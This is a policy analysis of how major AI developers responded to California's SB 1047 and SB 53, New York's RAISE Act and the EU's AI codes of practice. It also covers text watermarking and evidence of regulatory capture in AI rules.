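State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a detailed safety protocol before training began, and a new state board would have set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said it "could give the public a false sense of security" by focusing only on the most advanced models, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know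 About SB53*.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aims but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing safety protocols, and that objection applies to any state safety law, however mild. SB 1047 might soon have applied to OpenAI, but the federal regulation it preferred probably wouldn't have, because Congress was not close to passing a comparable law.

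Meta also opposed the bill, and Google and Microsoft asked for substantial changes. Anthropic asked for changes too. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits likely outweighed the harms, though it was still concerned about broad enforcement and reporting requirements (Fortune, 2024). Elon Musk backed the bill, even though it would probably have covered xAI's next models. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years (Fortune, 2024).

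After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow their report. A draft of the report had recommended that developers report publicly on how they acquire data, as well as on safety testing and security. In its response, Anthropic welcomed the attention to how labs protect their models from theft and test them for national security risks. SB 53 covers safety and security but does not require developers to describe their training data, possibly because California had already passed AB 2013.

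SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let companies report confidentially on the risks of models used only internally.

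SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and uses that definition to determine which risks a company has to write about. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 used nearly the same figures to determine when the government could block a model.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and signed it in December. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version but said they still wanted a federal law.

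| Bill | Developers it covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Newsom signed it, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Hochul negotiated changes |
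| RAISE Act, as signed | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Hochul signed it, December 2025 |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The endorsement is weak evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A $1 million penalty is also only 0.002% of revenue for a firm earning $50 billion. But Anthropic also asked for additions to the bill that could have burdened it, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules, though it asked for nothing on training data.

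After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it "a positive step", and OpenAI said it created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Lima-Strong reports that trade groups whose members include some of the large developers had urged Newsom to veto it. The companies' public statements may therefore make them look more supportive than they were, although a trade group's position can't be attributed to any one member.

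### The campaign to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support a federal law that would override state AI rules. That May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

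There is a good argument for a single national law, since models cross state lines and fifty different sets of rules would be hardest on small firms without legal departments. But the 2025 ban came without a federal safety law. Anthropic also prefers federal rules, but when it endorsed SB 53 it wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

A preemption ban that broad would probably have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 as well as any state safety law, so a company that lobbied for it was asking for relief from both data disclosure and safety rules. Anthropic's narrower "surgical" proposal of June 2026 would apparently not have affected AB 2013.

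### Who signed the European code

The EU allows a more direct comparison because developers could sign the parts of its voluntary code of practice, released in July 2025, separately. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty when they show they comply with the AI Act.

The code has three chapters. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and covers how developers assess and manage severe risks. The copyright chapter commits developers to respect opt-outs, keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites and accept complaints from rights holders. The transparency chapter commits them to fill in a form about each model, including where its training data came from and how they selected it. They give the parts about data to the AI Office on request but don't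 have to publish them. The law separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they sign the code.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all three chapters of the EU AI Code of Practice. Anthropic's announcement discusses safety frameworks and catastrophic risks but does not mention training data. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presents the signature as part of its European expansion and asks the EU to consider how its rules affect the supply of "AI's raw materials, including energy and training data". Google was openly reluctant, and its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warns that departures from EU copyright law or "requirements that expose trade secrets" could hold back AI in Europe. In remarks republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his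 company wanted to "find a way to be supportive" and welcomed direct contact with the AI Office.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act. He did not distinguish the safety chapter from the others in either complaint.

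xAI signed only the safety chapter. "xAI supports AI safety", the company said in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It described other parts of the Act and the code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

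Signing all three chapters is weak evidence that a company is willing to disclose its data. The signatories took on few duties beyond those in the Act and in return got an easier way to comply. Six months later, Blankvoort and colleagues could not find a public summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Refusing a chapter is more informative because it creates extra work for the company. xAI must now show by other means that it complies with the Act on transparency and copyright, and it accepted that work to avoid the code's terms. But its signature on the safety chapter may not mean much, since it scored zero for both risks and mitigations in that year's transparency index. xAI clearly preferred making a promise about safety to making one about data, but it hadn't shown much willingness to be open about either.

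### Why output marks are cheap

Most of the same companies have readily agreed to mark what their models produce, using two main methods. C2PA is an open standard for attaching a cryptographically signed note to a file, stating which tool made or edited it. The note is easily lost, for example in a screenshot. Google DeepMind's SynthID hides a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot.

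Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how a version of SynthID works for text. A language model often has several words that would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally uses a random number to pick one. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check how often the words match the choices the key would have produced.

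In a simplified case, suppose a passage contains 100 places where two words were equally likely. Text written without the key would match the key in about 50 of them by chance. Text written with the key would match in all 100, and might still match in 80 after some editing. The probability of 80 or more matches by chance is less than one in a billion. Short passages are harder to identify because they contain fewer of these choices. Computer code is also harder to identify because there is often only one right answer.

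Anthropic says the watermark has a negligible effect on speed and doesn't raise the price of using the model. When Google DeepMind watermarked answers for some Gemini users, their ratings did not differ significantly from other users' ratings. The developer adds the watermark while the model generates text, so it doesn't need to examine its training data.

For the same reason, the mark reveals nothing about that data. It may even help the developer keep its own models' text out of future training data.

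Marking AI output has some drawbacks for developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), a comparison of companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but was still looking at alternatives. OpenAI worried that people could remove the mark and that it would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write.

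Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Anthropic says it introduced its text watermark to comply. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives the same reason for extending its marks to text in the EU in October 2026. OpenAI had marked images voluntarily since 2024.

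A second voluntary code sets out how to meet the marking duty. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not xAI. OpenAI praises the code's ambition in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). Google signed but complained that overlapping labels could confuse people, as Massin (2026) explains in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

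Meta rejected a voluntary EU code on safety, copyright and documentation in 2025 but signed one on marking AI output a year later, so it did not object to European codes in general. The EU was about to gain the power to impose fines when Meta signed the second code, which may also have influenced its decision.

### The six companies compared

The table gives the main evidence of each company's position. "EU data chapters" means the copyright and transparency chapters of the 2025 code.

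| Company | Safety rules | Data disclosure rules | Output provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 (August 2024); signed the EU safety chapter (2025); welcomed SB 53 after it became law (September 2025) | Signed the EU data chapters (2025); urged California not to make developers tell owners about their works (December 2025) | C2PA on images since 2024; signed the EU marking code (2026) |
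| Anthropic | Gave the amended SB 1047 qualified support (August 2024); signed the EU safety chapter (2025); endorsed SB 53 (September 2025) | Signed the EU data chapters (2025); left training data out of its federal framework (June 2026) | Signed the EU marking code (July 2026); announced a text watermark (August 2026) |
| Google | Sought changes to SB 1047 (2024); signed the EU safety chapter (2025) | Signed the EU data chapters but warned about trade secrets (July 2025) | Developed SynthID; signed the EU marking code (July 2026) |
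| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 (2024); refused the EU safety chapter (July 2025); called SB 53 "a positive step" (September 2025) | Refused the EU data chapters (July 2025) | Labels and watermarks on AI images (2024); signed the EU marking code (2026) |
| Microsoft | Sought changes to SB 1047 (2024); signed the EU safety chapter (2025) | Signed the EU data chapters (2025) | Signed the EU marking code (2026) |
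| xAI | Musk backed SB 1047 (August 2024); signed the EU safety chapter (July 2025) | Refused the EU data chapters (July 2025); sued California over AB 2013 (December 2025) | No public position found; the Future of Life Institute found no watermark (November 2025) |

xAI's record best fits the premise that developers prefer safety regulation to data disclosure, though imperfectly, because the free speech argument in its lawsuit could also invalidate safety disclosure laws. Anthropic's record fits less strongly. It has backed several safety rules and asked for stricter ones, while saying almost nothing about data disclosure. But it hasn't campaigned against it as xAI has, so its silence may reflect a low priority as much as opposition.

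Meta refused both safety and data disclosure commitments in Europe and opposed SB 1047, the stricter Californian safety bill, so it does not fit the premise that developers support safety rules while resisting data disclosure. Microsoft's record shows no clear preference between the two. OpenAI and Google are harder to classify. Both have resisted detailed data disclosure and accept safety rules that are mild or national, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Google wanted it changed, and both asked for federal law to override state laws.

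If "provenance" includes output provenance, the premise is wrong for nearly all of them, since five of the six signed the marking code.

### How well each explanation fits

Fear of catastrophe explains Anthropic's record on safety bills better than anyone else's. Anthropic was the only one of these companies to endorse SB 53 before it became law, and it gave qualified support to the costlier SB 1047. Musk's support for SB 1047 also fits this explanation, but xAI's later secrecy about its safety work does not. Fear of catastrophe also doesn't explain why OpenAI opposed a duty to answer authors, or why Google worried about trade secrets.

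The companies' positions are mostly evidence against the view that they want rules to keep rivals out. A company that wanted protection from rivals should have preferred SB 1047, whose protocols and audits would have imposed much higher fixed costs than SB 53 does, but OpenAI and Meta opposed it. The changes to SB 53 also count against this view. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have had all the duties under the original $100 million threshold, but under the final one it only has to publish a short report on each model and report serious incidents. KQED quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition or "even just be accused" of it.

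Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 53 risked "entrenching the biggest players". This argument was stronger against SB 1047, because SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. Those developers could still benefit from a federal law that they had helped to write.

Fear of lawsuits and competitors best explains why the same company can have such different views on disclosing training data and watermarking outputs. A list of the works used in training could help plaintiffs and rivals in a way that a watermark could not. Companies also agreed to describe their data confidentially to the AI Office, which fits a fear of competitors particularly well. But neither fear explains why Meta refused the safety chapter or why OpenAI opposed SB 1047, because neither the chapter nor the bill would have required a company to tell authors what it had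 copied.

There is little evidence here that the companies opposed data disclosure because they doubted that tracing works. Google complained about trade secrets, xAI complained about over-reach, and OpenAI advised Californian legislators to look at deepfakes instead. A company that mainly thought tracing was impractical would presumably have said so.

Companies tend to accept rules that require what they already do and resist rules that would make them change, a simpler pattern that fits more of the evidence than any of these explanations. They accepted SB 53, general summaries of their data and marks on images, and they resisted SB 1047 and the duty to answer authors. The clearest exceptions are Anthropic and Musk on SB 1047. The pattern doesn't explain why companies find data disclosure so unwelcome, but it does mean that support for a mild safety law is poor evidence that a company wants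 regulation in general.

### Offers of confidential data audits

None of the companies offered a confidential audit of its training data in the statements behind the table. The documentation form in the EU code comes closest, since developers that sign the code must be ready to tell the AI Office where their data came from. But developers write these accounts themselves, and the AI Act requires similar documentation from companies that don't sign. Amodei has not said whether his embedded evaluators would see data records.

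In September 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors who were suing it examine its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet access. The lawyers had to keep what they saw confidential. A regulator could inspect the data under the same conditions, but OpenAI made this arrangement only after the authors sued.

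## Whether industry influence has changed AI rules

The companies' positions on bills show what they wanted, but not whether they got it or whether the public lost as a result. People who accuse an industry of regulatory capture often establish neither. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that such claims go far beyond the evidence, and they set out what a convincing one would need.

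### What would prove capture

Under their standard, anyone alleging capture should define the public interest precisely enough for others to dispute the definition. They should then show that a rule moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, that the industry intended the change, and that it did enough to explain an appreciable part of the change.

Wei and colleagues define capture without mentioning intent. Carpenter and Moss require intent and accept that they will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. They write at one point that the industry must "knowingly" push a rule away from the public interest. Read strictly, that would clear any developer that sincerely believed its lobbying was good for the public, however bad the result. It is more practical to ask whether the developer intended the change in the rule, since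 a letter or a meeting record can show that.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views and protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what a lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

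Another famous example of regulatory capture seems to be mistaken. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that there is essentially no evidence that the stations had used improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so showing that an industry benefited from one does very little to prove capture.

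Officials may also follow an industry's advice in good faith because people in the industry know more than they do. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that this can sometimes serve the public better than banning an activity or leaving it unregulated. His argument applies readily to AI because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does.

Capture also varies in how much harm it does. Suppose a disclosure law would bring a net gain of $60 million. If lobbying reduced that gain by $25 million, the law would still be worth having. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If lobbying reduced the gain by $70 million, the public would be $10 million worse off than with no law, which they call strong capture. They think strong capture is rare. Weak capture is different from weakening capture, in which rules become too lax. Carpenter and Moss suspect that pressure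 to loosen rules is now more common than attempts to shut out rivals.

### What policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, such as companies telling officials that regulation would make America lose its lead over China. Experts named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and influence over academics, for example by funding university laboratories, in 10. They named the withholding of information in nine interviews, and the status of company executives and influence over the media in seven each.

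The information companies withheld included the contents of their training data. Companies lobby to keep this data secret, and the secrecy can itself help them influence the rules. Legislators who can't find out what data developers hold will struggle to write a precise disclosure rule, and developers can then object that the rule is vague or unworkable.

Most experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and in two of them the expert doubted that it mattered. One said developers did not yet have successful businesses to protect, which is much less true now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost billions of dollars.

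A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they spend little extra while competitors have to catch up. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it already did, which fits the first part of this suggestion.

These interviews are good evidence of how companies try to influence policy, but they don't show that any rule changed as a result. The interviewer gave the experts a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most, which may have prompted some answers. The experts' view that companies had not captured American policy is nearly three years old and predates both the fight over SB 1047 and the de facto licensing of 2026.

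### Counting capture in news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles and concluded that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. They had drawn up a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and "playing victim", with help from seven experts who met weekly for ten months.

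Two researchers read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped partly for 44, and had nothing in common for the other 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance on which they couldn't agree. Discussion can correct oversights, but the two disagreed so often at first that another team might have reached a very different total.

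The choice of articles also affected the count. The experts had collected 25 of the articles for their coverage of regulation and attempts to control the narrative. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act.

| | Experts' 25 articles | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
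| Articles showing lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles showing officials moving to industry or back | 24% | 5% |
| Articles showing no capture mechanism | None | 15% |

Lobbying was more than ten times as common in the articles the experts had picked as in the Reuters articles. The Reuters figure may still understate the true rate, because companies do much of their lobbying in private and a news agency may never hear of it. Counts of news stories depend on what journalists covered and how the researchers classified it, so they can't establish how much companies lobbied or what they achieved.

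Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as disregarding existing law, don't involve influence over officials. An article about a developer's breach of copyright can therefore count as an instance of capture even if no rule changed. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their list can help anyone decide where to look for capture, but the count doesn't support their talk of an emergency.

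The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. In eight articles, governments adopted the industry's framing and also appealed to competitiveness. Those officials may have been repeating what companies had told them, or they may already have wanted economic growth.

Harshvardhan Pandit co-wrote both the paper and the study that graded the first EU data summaries. He and Birhane both work at the AI Accountability Lab, which still grades the summaries. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence about the industry. This overlap doesn't affect findings that anyone can check, such as the absence of crawled domains from the summaries.

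### Who gives American regulators evidence

Another concern is that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using public comments to American federal agencies, which must usually invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before deciding.

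Tran and colleagues collected comments from 40 AI-related consultations and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. After they removed very short comments and mass mailings, 2,664 comments remained. They then estimated how many sources each type of commenter cited, adjusting for comment length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Sources cited in a comment of typical length |
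|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Business | Same | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

In public comments, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. This is evidence against capture by information overload, because businesses should have cited more research than universities if they were overwhelming agencies with it. Wei and colleagues' interviews are consistent with this finding, since an expert mentioned overload in only one of them.

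The comparison has gaps, however. Information overload depends on the total amount of material, and businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group. Comparing comments of equal length also hides any advantage companies gain by writing longer ones. The comparison excluded technical claims without a citation. Companies can also rely on trade groups to make arguments for them, and trade groups cited about three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did.

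Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' effect. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they referred to comments. Other research they cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. An agency may therefore read a well-documented comment from a university and still do what a company asked in a poorly documented one.

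The researchers removed mass mailings, including nearly identical letters from people in the entertainment industry who objected that developers had trained on their work without consent or payment. Removing duplicates makes sense in a study of evidence, but it makes the results little help in judging how agencies treat authors and artists who complain without citing sources.

### Lobbying and campaign money

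Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies. That is an average of about €7 million each, and it covers all digital rules, not only those on AI. For a company that could be fined $1.5 billion over its training data summary, spending €7 million on lobbying would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the fine by about half a percentage point.

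Companies also get a large share of officials' time. Senior European Commission officials held 86% of their meetings on AI with industry during part of 2023, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Wei and colleagues give a figure of 77% for the whole year. They also cite a count of Washington lobbyists working on AI, which more than doubled in 2023. Industry had hired 85% of them. These figures show how much access companies had, but not whether officials accepted their proposals.

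In the United States, AI companies' backers have also put money into elections. Birhane and colleagues report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found a new super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Other groups campaigned for stronger safety rules. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly in November's midterm elections and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI had decided few races.

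The result is evidence that AI companies can't simply buy the legislators they want. But the threat of spending can influence politicians long before an election, and if a legislator drops a bill for fear of it, the election results won't show that. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz promised to support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who didn't. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

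### How the EU's disclosure form changed

The EU's public summary is a better test of influence over data disclosure, because anyone can compare the proposals, the draft form and the final form. In December 2023, European negotiators agreed to make developers publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The French government was still resisting a month later. COMMUNIA's *AI Act* (2024), a post by an association that defends the public domain, cites a Le Monde report that France was worried about the business secrets of developers such as Mistral. France wanted a third party to pass rights holders' requests to developers, instead of a public summary.

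The woman who wrote *The Ferry at Low Water* might have preferred the French plan. A public summary tells her almost nothing about her book, whereas a third party could have asked every developer about it, if developers had to answer. COMMUNIA objected that researchers and the public would lose access to the information. It also doubted that any office could handle the requests, since almost everyone who publishes online is a rights holder. It argued that listing training data wouldn't reveal trade secrets, just as a list of ingredients doesn't give away a recipe.

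France dropped its resistance on 2 February 2024, on conditions that included protecting business secrecy (Insurance Journal, 2024). Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had become a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to the company. Experts in two of Wei and colleagues' interviews mentioned his lobbying for a provision that would exempt Mistral from requirements in the AI Act. His role makes it plausible that Mistral influenced the French position, but the training data summary stayed public, so France did not get the change it had asked for.

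The Act left the details to the AI Office, and debate turned to the form. In June 2024 Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation proposed a blueprint for it. In the accompanying paper for Open Future, Warso (2024) argued that people had legitimate reasons besides copyright to know about training data. Some in the industry agreed, and a Hugging Face employee contributed to the blueprint, according to the company's *EU Training Data Transparency*.

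Most developers wanted to disclose less than rights holders and campaigners asked for. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (January 2025), a set of slides, summarizes developers' collective response to a 2024 consultation. Developers opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, the precise composition of their data, and how they processed it. Rights holders and campaigners wanted them to list every work. The slides also include the AI Office's first draft of the disclosure form, which the Commission changed considerably before adopting the final version in July.

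| | What Open Future and Mozilla wanted | Draft, January 2025 | Final form, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Exact sizes and composition | A figure for each type of data, in total and by source | One of three broad ranges for each type, in total only |
| Public datasets | A full list | Those above 5% of the category | Those above 3% of the public data of their type |
| Licensed data | Detailed disclosure | The amount of each type | Whether there is any, and of which types |
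| Other private datasets | A full list | Those above 5% of the category | Names only if already public |
| Crawled domains | The top 5% or 100,000 for each type | The top 10% for each type | The top 10%, "in a representative manner" across types |

The change to the first row is the closest match to what developers had asked for. If a developer trained on 4 trillion tokens of crawled text, 3 trillion from public datasets and 1 trillion under licence, a rival could have learned from the draft form that half of the text was crawled and an eighth was licensed. On the final form, the developer ticks a box for 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a range whose top is 10,000 times its bottom, and gives no breakdown by source.

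Other changes went against the developers. The Commission lowered the threshold for naming a public dataset from 5% to 3%. Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), written with Mozilla, had warned that a developer could divide a large dataset such as Common Crawl into pieces too small to report. The final form forbids this. The AI Office also asked for a larger share of domains than the blueprint had. Open Future complains, however, that the final wording may allow a single combined list in which large text sites crowd out the main sources of images and video.

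The draft let small firms list fewer domains unless their model posed systemic risks. The final form drops that exception, so all small firms can list fewer domains. The change would suit a European start-up with a very capable model, but it could equally come from the EU's general policy of sparing small firms paperwork.

The Act gives a workable account of the public interest, which is to help people enforce their rights while protecting trade secrets. By that standard, the changes did some harm, especially the vaguer rule on domains. They made little difference to the novelist. In the earlier example of a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, Books3 was so small that the developer would not have had to name it under either threshold. She also gained slightly, because the final notice recommends that developers answer questions about particular domains, a recommendation that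 was not in the January slides.

Whether companies caused the changes is much less clear. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) attributes them to "strong industry lobbying" but cites no letter or meeting. The Commission had other reasons to ask for less detail. The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is comprehensive "instead of technically detailed", and an official could reasonably think that requiring exact sizes for every source went too far.

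Rights holders and campaigners also lobbied the Commission, and were among the 111 organisations and individuals whose comments it considered. In *No concessions to Big Tech*, the European Federation of Journalists urged the AI Office to resist Big Tech. The French government was divided. MLex reported that the economy ministry wanted to promote start-ups such as Mistral, while the culture ministry was closer to rights holders. According to CSPLA (2024), the culture ministry's copyright advisory council, the culture minister had set up a task force to propose a form that France could support in Brussels.

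Campaigners have better evidence about the EU's voluntary code of practice, which the AI Office was overseeing at the same time. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that Meta's chief lobbyist refused to sign the code without significant changes and that Google cast doubt on its participation. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the investigators' conclusion that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process. The evidence makes it more likely that companies also lobbied over the form, but doesn't link any company to a particular change to the form.

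The evidence of industry influence is stronger in a dispute over data centres. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* prints Microsoft's proposed text on keeping data centre information confidential beside a nearly identical passage from the Commission. Two organisations are unlikely to write such similar passages independently. A developer's submission containing the three size ranges would be similar evidence of influence on the disclosure form. Without such a submission, the case that companies weakened the form rests on how closely some of the changes match what developers wanted.

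### Documented influence in American legislation

Evidence of industry influence is clearer in American legislatures, where lobbying has both succeeded and failed. The Senate almost unanimously rejected the ban on state AI laws that Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for in 2025.

The Assembly committee's account of California's SB 53 shows that opposition led legislators to drop the audits and lower the penalty, but not which opponent obtained which change. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything yet published about the EU form.

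Whether the changes amount to capture depends on whether they harmed the public. Dropping the audits is defensible if one doubts that there would have been enough competent auditors by 2030. Lowering the maximum penalty is harder to defend, because a higher one would have cost law-abiding companies nothing. If companies obtained that change, it was probably capture that weakened the law. It would still be "weak capture" in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because Californians are better off with the law than without it.
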